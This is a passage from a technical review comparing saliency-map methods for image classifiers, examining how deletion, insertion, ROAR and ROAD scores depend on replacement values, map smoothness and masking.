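Fel and colleagues also scored maps made from the first-order Sobol index, which ignores interactions between regions. These maps scored much worse than maps from the total index (0.170 against 0.121 on ResNet-50, where lower is better), and worse than a random order on EfficientNet and MobileNetV2. Sampling error is at least as likely an explanation as Fel and colleagues' conclusion that interactions are critical. The first-order indices of 121 regions sum to at most 1, so their average is at most 0.008. With 32 independent rows of masks and roughly normal scores, the standard error of each index would be about 0.25. The total index doesn't have this problem, because its estimate compares pictures that differ in a single region.

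In Novello and colleagues' 2022 tests, HSIC had the best deletion score of any gradient-free method on every network. It beat every white-box method on only two networks. Integrated Gradients was well ahead of it on EfficientNet, and SmoothGrad was slightly ahead on MobileNetV2, with overlapping error bars, though the paper claims that EfficientNet was the only exception. HSIC's margin on VGG16 is also uncertain, because the paper's main table lists Grad-CAM++ at 0.125 and the appendix lists it at 0.105, much closer to HSIC's 0.099.

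### Why does insertion give a different order?

RISE leads on insertion for all four networks, including against the gradient-based methods. The cells again give the 2021 score first.

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | EfficientNet | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.233 / – | 0.166 / – | 0.115 / – | 0.138 / – |
| Plain gradient | 0.363 / 0.357 | 0.303 / 0.286 | 0.229 / 0.224 | 0.253 / 0.246 |
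| Gradient times input | 0.194 / 0.363 | 0.219 / 0.272 | 0.098 / 0.220 | 0.126 / 0.231 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.264 / 0.386 | 0.237 / 0.276 | 0.143 / 0.248 | 0.166 / 0.258 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.445 / 0.379 | 0.374 / 0.229 | 0.299 / 0.172 | 0.307 / 0.246 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.524 / – | 0.438 / – | 0.393 / – | 0.419 / – |
| Occlusion | 0.154 / – | 0.115 / – | 0.152 / – | 0.135 / – |
| LIME | – / 0.472 | – / 0.273 | – / 0.223 | – / 0.384 |
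| KernelSHAP | – / 0.480 | – / 0.393 | – / 0.367 | – / 0.383 |
| RISE | 0.546 / 0.554 | 0.484 / 0.485 | 0.439 / 0.439 | 0.443 / 0.443 |
| Sobol | 0.370 / 0.370 | 0.313 / 0.313 | 0.309 / 0.309 | 0.331 / 0.331 |
| HSIC, accurate version | – / 0.481 | – / 0.395 | – / 0.366 | – / 0.392 |

Integrated Gradients was nearly the best method on deletion in 2021, but it was barely better than a random order on insertion. Grad-CAM did much worse than Integrated Gradients on deletion but came close to RISE on insertion. Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM both use gradients, so the access a method needs can't explain why their results differ.

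Novello and colleagues suggest that a map's spread affects its deletion and insertion scores in opposite ways. Deletion removes the decisive details at once if the map is sharp, whereas insertion with a spread-out map restores those details together with their surroundings, which helps the network recognise the object on an otherwise empty canvas. When they tested this on MobileNetV2 by changing HSIC's grid from 6 × 6 to 10 × 10 cells, the deletion score improved from 0.097 to 0.090 but the insertion score worsened from 0.402 to 0.340.

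Grid size may account for much of Sobol's poor performance, since its 11 × 11 grid was finer than the 7 × 7 grids of RISE and HSIC. Sobol's insertion score of 0.331 on MobileNetV2 is roughly what the trend for HSIC predicts for a grid that fine. Testing Sobol with a 7 × 7 grid would show how much of the difference is due to grid size.

Fel et al. and Novello et al. both prefer deletion because most of its score comes from images close to the original, whereas the insertion score depends heavily on how the model responds to a nearly empty image. Their own methods also do better on deletion. Whether either test is fair to methods that don't mask the input is a separate question.

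### Can scores be compared across papers?

RISE's insertion score on ResNet-50 is 0.727 in its own paper, but 0.546 in the test by Fel and colleagues and 0.554 in the one by Novello and colleagues. These drops of more than 0.17 are nearly three times the gap between the best and worst methods in the RISE paper. The starting image probably explains most of the difference, since Petsiuk and colleagues began with a blurred copy, Fel and colleagues with grey and Novello and colleagues with black. Other methods' scores also fell, LIME's from 0.694 to 0.472 and Grad-CAM's from 0.677 to 0.524. Comparing a new method's score from a black starting image with the RISE paper's 2018 figures would therefore make the method look far worse than it is.

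The methods' ranking also changes. On ResNet-50 deletion, Integrated Gradients was slightly ahead of RISE in 2021 but clearly behind it in 2022. On insertion, SmoothGrad beat Integrated Gradients by 0.18 in 2021 but trailed it by 0.007 in 2022. The two tests used different replacement colours, images and versions of the network, so we can't tell from the published results which difference changed the ranking.

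LIME is an even clearer case. On VGG16, it came second to RISE in 2018, but in 2022 Novello and colleagues reported deletion and insertion scores of 0.258 and 0.273 for it. A random order of superpixels would also give nearly equal scores. If they had included a random order for comparison, the problem would have been easy to notice.

In the deletion test by Fel and colleagues, occlusion scored worse than a random order on all four networks. In the RISE paper, it was the weakest of the four methods on ResNet-50, but not by much. Fel and colleagues used smaller patches, 20 pixels wide, which could make the map noisier. But noise would only bring the score closer to that of a random order, whereas a map would have to rank the important regions last to score far worse than random.

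Occlusion's poor scores probably come from a reversed sign. When both tests use the same replacement, reversing the order of the regions swaps the deletion and insertion scores. A reversed Occlusion map would therefore have scored 0.154 on deletion and 0.350 on insertion for ResNet-50, which are ordinary results close to those of the plain gradient. On VGG16 it would have scored 0.115 on deletion, slightly better than Grad-CAM. Fel and colleagues also describe Occlusion inconsistently. Their appendix correctly uses the fall in the score when a region is hidden, but their overview uses the score that remains, which is highest for the regions that matter least.

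HSIC's lead over Sobol may partly reflect different test conditions, because Novello and colleagues probably copied Sobol's scores from the 2021 paper. All eight Sobol scores in their 2022 paper match the 2021 scores to the third decimal, although the 2021 test used twice as many images. Two separate tests would be unlikely to agree so closely.

### Results on newer models

The highest insertion scores of 2026 come from methods that search for the best regions. Gu and colleagues tested such searches on two versions of the image model CLIP and on ResNet-101. On CLIP ViT-L/14, a transformer, the searches far outscored RISE, HSIC and several gradient-based methods. On correctly classified pictures, a greedy search reached an insertion score of 0.843, or 0.868 when it started from TRACE's regions.

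Like the text searches, these searches optimise nearly the same quantity that the test measures, and a better insertion score can come with a worse deletion score. On ResNet-101, starting from TRACE improved insertion from 0.841 to 0.848 but worsened deletion from 0.130 to 0.142. On the convolutional version of CLIP, insertion improved from 0.668 to 0.685 and deletion worsened from 0.046 to 0.072.

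*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares methods on ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes a picture as a sequence of 16×16-pixel squares. The test used 565 pictures from 50 ImageNet classes, with exact outlines of the objects instead of boxes. It included two layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) methods, which pass the target score back from the output layer by layer. Each neuron divides its share of the score among its inputs according to how much they contributed. Like gradient-based methods, LRP needs full access to the network. Pixel flipping is the deletion test stopped early, here after 20% of the removals, and its values are on a different scale from the deletion scores above.

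| Method | Pointing game (higher is better) | Pixel flipping (lower is better) | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.361 | 8.08 | 0.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.706 | 7.02 | 1.12 |
| LRP-γ | 0.873 | 6.64 | 0.08 |
| AttnLRP | 0.855 | 6.43 | 0.10 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.961 | 7.50 | 6.71 |

KernelSHAP, the only gradient-free method in this table, won the pointing game by a wide margin. Part of its lead comes from giving every pixel in a superpixel the same score. The highest-scoring "point" is therefore a whole region, which counts as a hit if any of its pixels lies on the object. When the researchers instead picked one pixel at random from that region, KernelSHAP lost its lead.

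On pixel flipping, KernelSHAP scored better than the plain gradient but worse than SmoothGrad and both LRP methods, although it took about 67 times as long as AttnLRP. Methods with adjustable settings used the ones that located objects best in a preliminary test, so other settings might improve their pixel-flipping scores. LRP methods also scored best on pixel flipping for VGG16 and ResNet-50. The deletion tables of 2018, 2021 and 2022 include no LRP method, so they may understate what a user with full access to the network can achieve.

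## Do the scores favour methods that mask the input?

Masking methods hide parts of a picture and measure how the target score changes. The deletion test does the same with the parts that a map ranks highest, so a masking method might score well because the test repeats the measurement behind its map, even if the map describes the network no better than a gradient-based map does. This would undermine a common reading of the published scores. For example, *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2024) states that black-box methods outperform white-box methods on current benchmarks, which it scores as insertion minus deletion.

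### When RISE's order is the best possible

Suppose that each region makes a separate contribution to the target score:

$$f(S) = b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i$$

Here $S$ is the set of visible regions, $b$ is the score of the fully hidden picture, and $w_i$ is what revealing region $i$ adds to the score, whatever else is visible. With binary masks and unlimited samples, the importance RISE gives region $i$ minus the mean score is $(1 - p)\,w_i$, so RISE ranks the regions by $w_i$.

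In the deletion test, removing a set $R$ of $k$ regions leaves a score of

$$f(D) - \sum_{i \in R} w_i$$

where $D$ is the set of all regions. No set of $k$ regions lowers the score more than the $k$ regions with the largest $w_i$. RISE's order therefore gives the lowest possible value at every step, and with it the lowest possible area. The same reasoning gives it the highest possible insertion score.

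The proof requires RISE and the test to use the same replacement value, because $w_i$ is the effect of replacing region $i$ with that value. In this additive model, Integrated Gradients also gives each region exactly $w_i$ if its reference picture matches the test's replacement and we add up the scores of the region's pixels. The advantage comes from sharing the replacement value, which a gradient-based method can also do.

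Some masking methods lack the advantage even in an additive model. If three regions contribute 0.5, 0.2 and −0.3 to the model's score, the Sobol method ranks them by the squares of these numbers and puts the −0.3 region second. Removing that region raises the model's score, which worsens the deletion result.

Real networks also combine evidence from several regions. Suppose region A adds 0.4 by itself, and B and C together add 0.6 only when both are visible, so that $f = 0.4a + 0.6bc$. At $p = 0.5$, the average effects that determine RISE's ranking are 0.4 for A and 0.3 each for B and C. Occlusion gives 0.4 to A and 0.6 each to B and C.

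| Order | Method that gives it | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | RISE | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| B, C, A | Occlusion | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| B, A, C | neither | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The best deletion order removes B first, which destroys the joint contribution of B and C, and then removes A. Neither method finds this order, although both hide regions of the input. RISE finds the best insertion order. Masking methods like these therefore measure something close to what the tests measure, but unlike the search methods, they do not optimise the scores directly. This fits the 2022 deletion results, in which Integrated Gradients beat every masking method on EfficientNet.

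### How the replacement value can decide the winner

A region's effect on the score depends on what replaces it. Suppose the whole picture scores 0.9 and contains two regions whose effects add up. Region A is a large, smooth, bright surface, and region B has a fine pattern. Painting A black lowers the score by 0.5, and painting B black lowers it by 0.2. Blurring A hardly changes it, so the score falls by only 0.1, but blurring B destroys its pattern and lowers the score by 0.3.

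RISE with black masks ranks A first, while RISE with blurred masks ranks B first. The table gives the deletion score of each order.

| Order | Test replaces pixels with black | Test blurs pixels |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.475 | 0.75 |
| B, then A | 0.625 | 0.65 |

Each version of RISE wins the test that uses its own replacement and loses the other one. A gradient-based map that ranks A first would also win with black and lose with blur. The choice of replacement therefore determines which map wins, and someone who evaluates the maps with only one replacement would not notice this.

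Brunke and colleagues found such a reversal when they compared RISE with Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, using one picture of a flamingo. RISE won the deletion test when the test blurred the removed pixels, but lost when the test set them to zero after preprocessing. RISE's own masks use the same value, so one would expect the opposite. One picture can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a shared replacement value doesn't guarantee a win.

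Brunke and colleagues also point out that RISE did better on the deletion test when the test blurred pixels than when it replaced them with the value RISE uses for masking. They conclude that using the same replacement in the method and the test does not improve RISE's result. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with Grad-CAM, because blurring may lower the network's score faster for any map.

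In the original RISE tests, the constant grey used for deletion matches RISE's masks, but the blurred image used to start insertion does not. RISE beat Grad-CAM on both tests, so this match cannot fully explain its results.

Starting from a blurred image also has a weakness. Brunke and colleagues note that the amount of blur used in the RISE paper can leave the class probability well above zero. The test then begins with a picture the network partly recognises, and the map gets no credit for the evidence that survived the blur. In their own tests, they blurred twice as strongly, which brought the probability close to zero.

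### Should a comparison leave out masking methods?

In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) improve gradient-based maps for transformers by removing or rescaling parts of the backward pass. They compare many methods on eight kinds of network but leave out black-box methods, partly because of the computation they require. More importantly, they say, "black-box methods can be seen as directly optimizing the faithfulness metrics". They invoke Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Deletion scores only approximate the qualities of a good map, so a method that optimises them may score well without producing maps that have those qualities.

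This objection is strongest against methods that search for the order with the best score. For RISE, the three-region example shows that the overlap is only partial. Leaving out gradient-free methods doesn't remove the problem, because a gradient-based method can also be tuned to raise the score. Muzellec and colleagues filter gradient-based maps to improve them, choosing the filter's strength on training pictures to maximise insertion minus deletion.

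The overlap is arguably also a merit. A user who wants to know whether a classifier would still recognise a horse without the watermark in the corner can find out by covering the watermark and running the model. It would be odd to penalise a method for measuring this directly. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) goes further and treats even the order found by a brute-force search for the best test score as a valid explanation, related to Occlusion.

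However, a map with a good deletion score under grey replacement may not predict the effect of blurring or of a slight change in brightness. A user interested in slight changes would do better with a gradient, even if its deletion score is worse.

The CLEVR-XAI paper proposes a use for the search that avoids Goodhart's problem. Ideally, a comparison would include a random order as the lower reference and the best order found by a search as the upper one. On a deletion test in which higher scores are better, Mehri and colleagues' correction raised one gradient-based method, FullGrad+, from 44.2 to 63.1 on the transformer ViT-B, where a random order scored 26.5. That is a large improvement, but without an upper reference it is unclear how much higher the score could go.

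### Masked pictures are unlike the training data

When grey patches cover part of a photograph, a classifier trained on ordinary photographs may give it a lower score because it differs from the training data, not because evidence is missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They took a ResNet-50 that classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with the average colour. Its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore contained enough information to classify most pictures, but the original network could not use it.

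This problem doesn't necessarily favour masking methods. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) separates two causes of a falling score in the deletion test: the loss of information and the isolation of the remaining pixels. Deleting pixels in the order given by a grainy map leaves speckles, as random removal does, whereas following a RISE map removes connected patches and leaves the rest of the picture intact. The speckles may therefore improve gradient-based methods' deletion scores, which would be another reason why Integrated Gradients does so much better on deletion than on insertion.

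A test in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) fits this explanation. The test filled in removed pixels from their surroundings to avoid visible artefacts. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, removing pixels in the order given by Integrated Gradients lowered the score by far the fastest at first, but the fall then stalled. The review links this to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that mislead a network, and notes that Occlusion and LRP did not encounter this problem. A steep early fall can thus mean that a map ranks highly the pixels whose removal confuses the network, which are not always the pixels that normally support its prediction.

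Chance also affects the scores when inputs are unfamiliar to the model. Hase and colleagues describe a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only a special mask symbol, which never appeared in the sentiment training, so the model's output for it depends largely on chance in the training run. A masking method and the deletion test may then agree because both use this same arbitrary output.

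### Retraining the network after removal

Hooker and colleagues propose a test that makes the damaged pictures familiar. They call it ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Make a map for every picture in the training set and the test set.
2. In each picture, replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels with the average colour. Make further copies of both sets with 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels replaced.
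3. Train new networks from scratch on each damaged training set.
4. Measure their accuracy on the matching test set. The lower it is, the better the map was at finding informative pixels.

They applied ROAR to ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food-101 (photographs of dishes), and averaged each result over five networks. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, standard SmoothGrad and Guided Backprop, which blocks negative signals on the way back through the network, did no better than a random order. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

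ROAR included no gradient-free method, so its results don't show whether masking methods would keep their lead. Computing time is an obvious obstacle to testing them this way. ImageNet has 1.28 million training pictures and 50,000 test pictures, so RISE with 8,000 masks per picture would need 10.6 billion model runs before the first retraining. At the speed Fel and colleagues measured on one graphics processor, this would take about 200 days.

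ROAR also answers a different question from the deletion test. The new networks may rely on other pixels than the original one did, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Their own demonstration on artificial data shows how much this matters. Each data point has 16 features, given by

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}$$

The label depends only on whether $z$ is positive. The vector $\mathbf{a}$ is nonzero for only four of the 16 features, so only these contain information about the label. All 16 also contain a much larger shared noise $\eta$, multiplied by fixed numbers $\mathbf{d}$, and a small independent noise $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$. When Hooker and colleagues removed the 12 uninformative features first, the original linear model's accuracy fell quickly, but the accuracy of retrained models did not fall until informative features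 were removed. They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly gives a good score to this ranking, which is the worst possible.

But the original model does use the 12 features. The least-squares weights are proportional to

$$a_i - d_i\, \frac{\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{d}}{\|\mathbf{d}\|^2 + 0.01}$$

and the second term is generally nonzero even where $a_i = 0$. The model uses the uninformative features to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the others. Removing them really does break this model, so the deletion test is right about the model, and ROAR is right about where the data contain the label. Hase and colleagues make the same distinction in general terms. For a single trained model, they write, there is no ambiguity about why its confidence fell, because the features changed and the prediction changed with them.

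Retraining seems to have its own bias, towards smooth maps. A network trained on pictures with scattered gaps can learn to fill them in from neighbouring pixels, but it can't restore a whole missing object. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a ROAR test on CIFAR-10 in which removing up to 70% of the pixels in the order given by Integrated Gradients did not reduce accuracy. Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation, which produce smooth maps, did best. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), in a version for a 2026 workshop, reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and its successor, ROAD. A good ROAR result for RISE would therefore not be enough to rule out that the scores favour masking methods, since their maps are smooth too.

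### What the shape of the mask reveals

Retraining creates another difficulty, because the new network can learn from the shape of the gaps. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. Given a perfect map, the test replaces the object with a grey patch, which still shows where the object was. The retrained network can then classify every picture correctly, so ROAR would rate the perfect map as useless.

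Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe this with mutual information, which measures how much one variable tells us about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the picture after replacement. Then

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The left side is what the damaged picture reveals about the class, which determines the test result. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, the only part the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third is what knowing the mask would add to the damaged picture, and it is zero if the gaps are plainly visible. In the left-or-right task, the three terms are 0, 1 and 0 bits, so the picture still reveals the class completely. If the replacement hid the gaps perfectly, the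 last term would be 1 and the total would be 0, as it should be.

Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the masks from CIFAR-10 images. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for one trained on the full pictures. They conclude that this leak affects many earlier evaluations with a fixed replacement colour, including those of Petsiuk and colleagues. The conclusion is better supported for tests with retraining, because in the ordinary deletion test the network has not learned what the masks mean. A mask's outline can still mislead it, however.

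They make the replaced pixels hard to notice. Each removed pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones, plus a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves for all of them together. The resulting test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), requires no retraining.

Rong and colleagues compared how different versions of the test rank eight attribution methods. The table gives the rank correlations between these versions.

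| Versions compared | Fixed colour | Noisy average of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least important pixels first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least important pixels first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, the order of removal completely changed which methods looked good. With the new replacement, the results were much more consistent, and retraining made little difference. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

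Consistency does not prove that the ranking is right, since two versions of a test can share a bias. The eight methods were Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop and three variants of each, so this test also provides no evidence about masking methods. ROAD would still be a useful test for RISE, because it replaces pixels differently from RISE's masks. It would work best for small gaps, because averaging across a large gap produces a smooth patch that a network may detect as artificial or misclassify as sky.

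### Leaving patches out of a transformer

With vision transformers, a masking method can avoid replacement values. These models take an image as a sequence of patches, called tokens, and the sequence can be shorter than usual, so the method can drop the hidden patches instead of filling them in.

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) studies missingness bias, the errors that arise when a network responds to whatever replaces the masked part of an image. Transformers showed significantly less of it than a ResNet on all three of the paper's measures, even when the masked squares were black. Dropping the tokens for those squares reduced it further. LIME's maps for the transformer, and for a ResNet retrained with missing regions, also looked substantially different from those for a standard ResNet. The paper acknowledges that a more natural-looking map is not necessarily a better one,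 because a network may rely on evidence that people would not expect.

Dropping tokens would also make the overlap between method and test easier to study, since a masking method and a deletion test could remove parts of the image in the same way without choosing a fill colour. But someone who can only send pictures to an interface cannot drop tokens, and RISE's half-transparent mask edges have no equivalent when a square is either present or absent. The transformer may also have seen only complete sequences in training, in which case a shortened one would be unfamiliar too.

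### How reliable are the scores?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) borrows its approach from psychology, where researchers check whether a personality test gives consistent results before they trust it. It examines three kinds of agreement:

- Inter-rater reliability is high if different pictures rank the saliency methods in the same order.
- Inter-method reliability is high if the scores of two saliency methods rise and fall together from picture to picture.
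- Internal consistency is high if different metrics agree about the same saliency method.

According to Brunke and colleagues, the study used two replacements, the average colour of the data and random noise, and found that deletion-type scores depend on which one the test uses. Rong and colleagues describe the agreement between metrics as "alarmingly low". Brunke and colleagues object that random noise changes with each run, which could affect the findings, but they found the same dependence with fixed replacements.

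The best method may really differ from picture to picture, so low agreement between pictures isn't always a fault of the metric. But it does limit what we can learn from an average. If one method beats another on 55% of 2,000 pictures, its lead is 4.5 standard errors above an even split and very unlikely to be due to chance, yet picking it as the winner on the next picture is little better than tossing a coin. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) adds that a reliable metric need not be valid. For example, a metric that always rewarded the smoothest map would be perfectly consistent, even if the smoothest map were wrong.

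Mehri and colleagues' Symmetric Relevance Gain score resolves part of the disagreement by combining both orders of removal. In their tables, it equals the average of the accuracy lost when the most important parts are removed first and the accuracy kept when the least important are removed first. A network that is very sensitive to the replacement loses more accuracy in both tests, which raises the first result and lowers the second. The effect therefore largely cancels, and a random order scores close to 50. On the transformer DeiT3-H, a map made from raw attention weights beat DecompX by 4.8 points in the first test and lost by 4.7 in the second. Their combined scores were 65.2 and 65.1.

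The choice of replacement still matters when the orders are combined. In the example with the smooth and the patterned region, the order that starts with A has an insertion score 0.15 above its deletion score when hidden pixels are replaced with black, but 0.10 below it when they are replaced with blur. In the title of their 2024 paper, which Mehri and colleagues cite, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff call for decoupling the ranking test from the way it hides pixels. Yet the usual definition leaves the replacement open. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) describes the deletion score as the area under a curve in which an unspecified "placeholder value" replaces the removed features.

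When a method is corrected for unfamiliar inputs, it can overlap with its test again if the test uses the same correction. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) pairs RISE+, a modified RISE, with Deletion+, a modified deletion test. On ResNet50, RISE+ improved on RISE by 14% in the ordinary deletion test and by 25% in Deletion+. If RISE+ and Deletion+ share the same correction, as their names suggest, the 14% figure is more trustworthy.

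Sarpong and Commey recommend in their 2026 survey that authors report the reference value and the distribution of perturbations used to make each map. Reporting the same details for the test would let readers see which methods share its replacement value. A comparison between masking and gradient-based methods should also test with at least one replacement that none of the methods used to make its maps. If a masking method leads only when the test uses that method's replacement value, the shared value is probably the reason.

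## Do the rankings hold when maps are smoothed or the right answer is known?

A RISE map made with a 7 × 7 grid has about 49 independent values, while a gradient map of the same picture has one for each of 50,176 pixels, and these fluctuate strongly between neighbouring pixels. Most comparisons therefore mix the effect of how much access to the model a method needs with the effect of how finely its map divides the picture. A gradient-based map may score worse only because nobody averaged out its noise.

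Suppose each pixel of a gradient map holds the right value plus an independent random error five times as large. Ranking the pixels would give an almost random order. Averaging over blocks of 32 × 32 pixels, roughly the size of a RISE cell, would divide the error by √1,024 = 32, leaving an error of 16% of the right value. The blocks would then rank in nearly the right order, although averaging adds no information about the model and erases any detail smaller than a block.

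### Why gradient maps are noisy

Muzellec and colleagues measured the difference with the Fourier transform, which separates a map into frequencies, from low ones for broad patches to high ones for changes between neighboring pixels. They averaged each method's spectra over 1,000 ImageNet images. Maps from gradient-based methods had more high-frequency power than those from gradient-free methods, with Grad-CAM in between.

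They traced much of this power to max-pooling, which shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small window. In the backward pass, the cell that held the largest value receives the whole derivative, and the others get zero. In a window of 2 × 2 cells, a derivative of 1 becomes 1, 0, 0 and 0, whereas average-pooling would give each cell 0.25. Repeated over the whole picture, this uneven split produces a checkerboard pattern. High-frequency power jumped at each pooling step of ResNet50 and VGG16, even in untrained networks, so training can't be the main cause. It fell when average-pooling replaced max-pooling. Striding, or moving the window by more than one cell at a time, also contributes. In VGG16, a stride of 1 reduced the high frequencies, though a stride of 4 was no worse than a stride of 2.

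Muzellec and colleagues consider the high frequencies uninformative because the gradient predicts the effect of small changes to the picture almost as well without them. Zero, shuffled and random gradients did much worse. But the test is easy to pass when the change to the picture is smooth, because the removed frequencies then have no effect on the prediction. Only finely patterned changes can show what the filter discards. The high-frequency derivatives are also correct, and someone studying how a network responds to tiny, finely patterned disturbances would want to keep them.

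### Filtering the gradients

The filter, called FORGrad, works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient and its Fourier transform.
2. Remove all frequencies above a cutoff and transform the rest back.
3. Use the filtered gradient in place of the original one, for example in SmoothGrad's average.

Muzellec and colleagues chose one cutoff for each combination of network and method. They tried a range of cutoffs on 1,280 ImageNet pictures, kept the one with the highest insertion minus deletion score, and tested it on 1,280 other pictures. In their example for gradient times input, the best cutoff was 10, on a scale where 224 means no filtering. The filtered gradient has at most about 310 independent values, much closer to RISE's 49 than to the 50,176 of an unfiltered gradient.

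The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score before and after filtering, and higher values are better. ConvNeXt is a more recent convolutional network, and ViT is a transformer.

| Method | ResNet50V2 | ConvNeXt | ViT | Seconds per 100 maps, ResNet50V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 → 0.28 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 | 0.78 → 0.89 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.16 → 0.16 | 0.73 → 0.77 |
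| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 | 42.7 → 41.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 | 46.6 → 48.3 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.36 → 0.36 | −0.02 → 0.05 | 0.17 → 0.17 | 42.1 → 40.9 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 → 0.35 | −0.09 → 0.01 | 0.16 → 0.15 | 41.5 → 40.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 0.03 | – | 5.24 |
| HSIC | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 456 |
| Sobol | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 578 |
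| RISE | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 626 |

On ResNet50V2, filtering raised SmoothGrad's score above those of HSIC and Sobol, and SmoothGrad took about a thirteenth of RISE's running time. RISE still scored best on ResNet50V2 and ConvNeXt, while filtered Integrated Gradients led narrowly on ViT. Filtering raised the highest gradient-based score on ResNet50V2 by only 0.01, because SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad already scored 0.36 without it.

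Filtering the finished map instead of the gradient usually helped less, giving SmoothGrad 0.32 rather than 0.37. On ConvNeXt, filtering the gradient lowered Integrated Gradients' score from 0.11 to 0.07. Tuning could have selected no filter, so the cutoff that did best on the tuning pictures evidently did not suit the test pictures.

Muzellec and colleagues conclude that filtered gradient-based methods "dominate the top-5 rankings". They base this on a different score, which adds μFidelity to insertion minus deletion and subtracts a measure of how much the map changes when they add noise to the picture. Even by this score, every network had at least one other method in its top five. Grad-CAM came fifth on ResNet50V2, and Sobol came fourth on ConvNeXt and third on ViT.

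The noise measure also seems to depend on the units of the map. On ConvNeXt, it is 4 × 10⁻¹³ for filtered VarGrad and 0.15 for RISE, probably because VarGrad's values are tiny, not because its maps are that much more stable. Without the noise measure, filtered SmoothGrad-Squared scores 0.82 on ResNet50V2, Sobol 0.81, HSIC 0.80 and RISE 0.75, so the gradient-based methods' lead nearly disappears.

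### Does the score simply reward smooth maps?

Muzellec and colleagues checked this with two kinds of random maps. One had a single smooth blob in a random place, and the other had the same pixel values scattered over the picture.

| Map | Deletion | Insertion | Insertion minus deletion | μFidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.127 | 0.316 | 0.189 | 0.390 |
| Random blob | 0.205 | 0.187 | −0.018 | 0.140 |
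| Random scattered pixels | 0.138 | 0.179 | 0.041 | 0.310 |

Smoothness alone therefore doesn't raise a map's score. A blob in the wrong place can't show whether smoothness helps when a map highlights the right place, but the effect of HSIC's grid size on insertion suggests that it does.

The scattered map contains no information about the network, yet it scored almost as well on deletion as the plain gradient. This supports the suspicion that scattered removals confuse a network by themselves. The scattered map's μFidelity of 0.31 is also suspect, since a random map should score about zero. RISE scored only slightly higher on the same network, at 0.34, so its low μFidelity is weak evidence about the quality of its maps.

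The replacement value again affects the result. When the test on ResNet50V2 replaced pixels with random noise instead of zero, filtering still improved most gradient-based methods. But filtered SmoothGrad reached only 0.21, while RISE scored 0.34 and HSIC 0.36. With zero as the replacement, filtered SmoothGrad came within 0.04 of RISE's score and exceeded HSIC's.

### Tuning on the score used for judging

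Tuning a cutoff on one set of pictures and testing it on another guards against overfitting to the first set. The cutoff can still exploit weaknesses in the score, because tuning and testing use the same score. RISE, Sobol and HSIC also have settings that affect this score, such as the grid size, and a fair comparison would tune those too.

Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer*, tested tuned settings against a separate measure. Their gradient-based method, FAMPE, moves from the picture towards a point where the network's prediction changes, adding up gradients along the way. At each step it averages the gradients of 20 noisy copies of the picture. FAMPE scales the copies' low frequencies by a setting α and their high frequencies by 1 − α.

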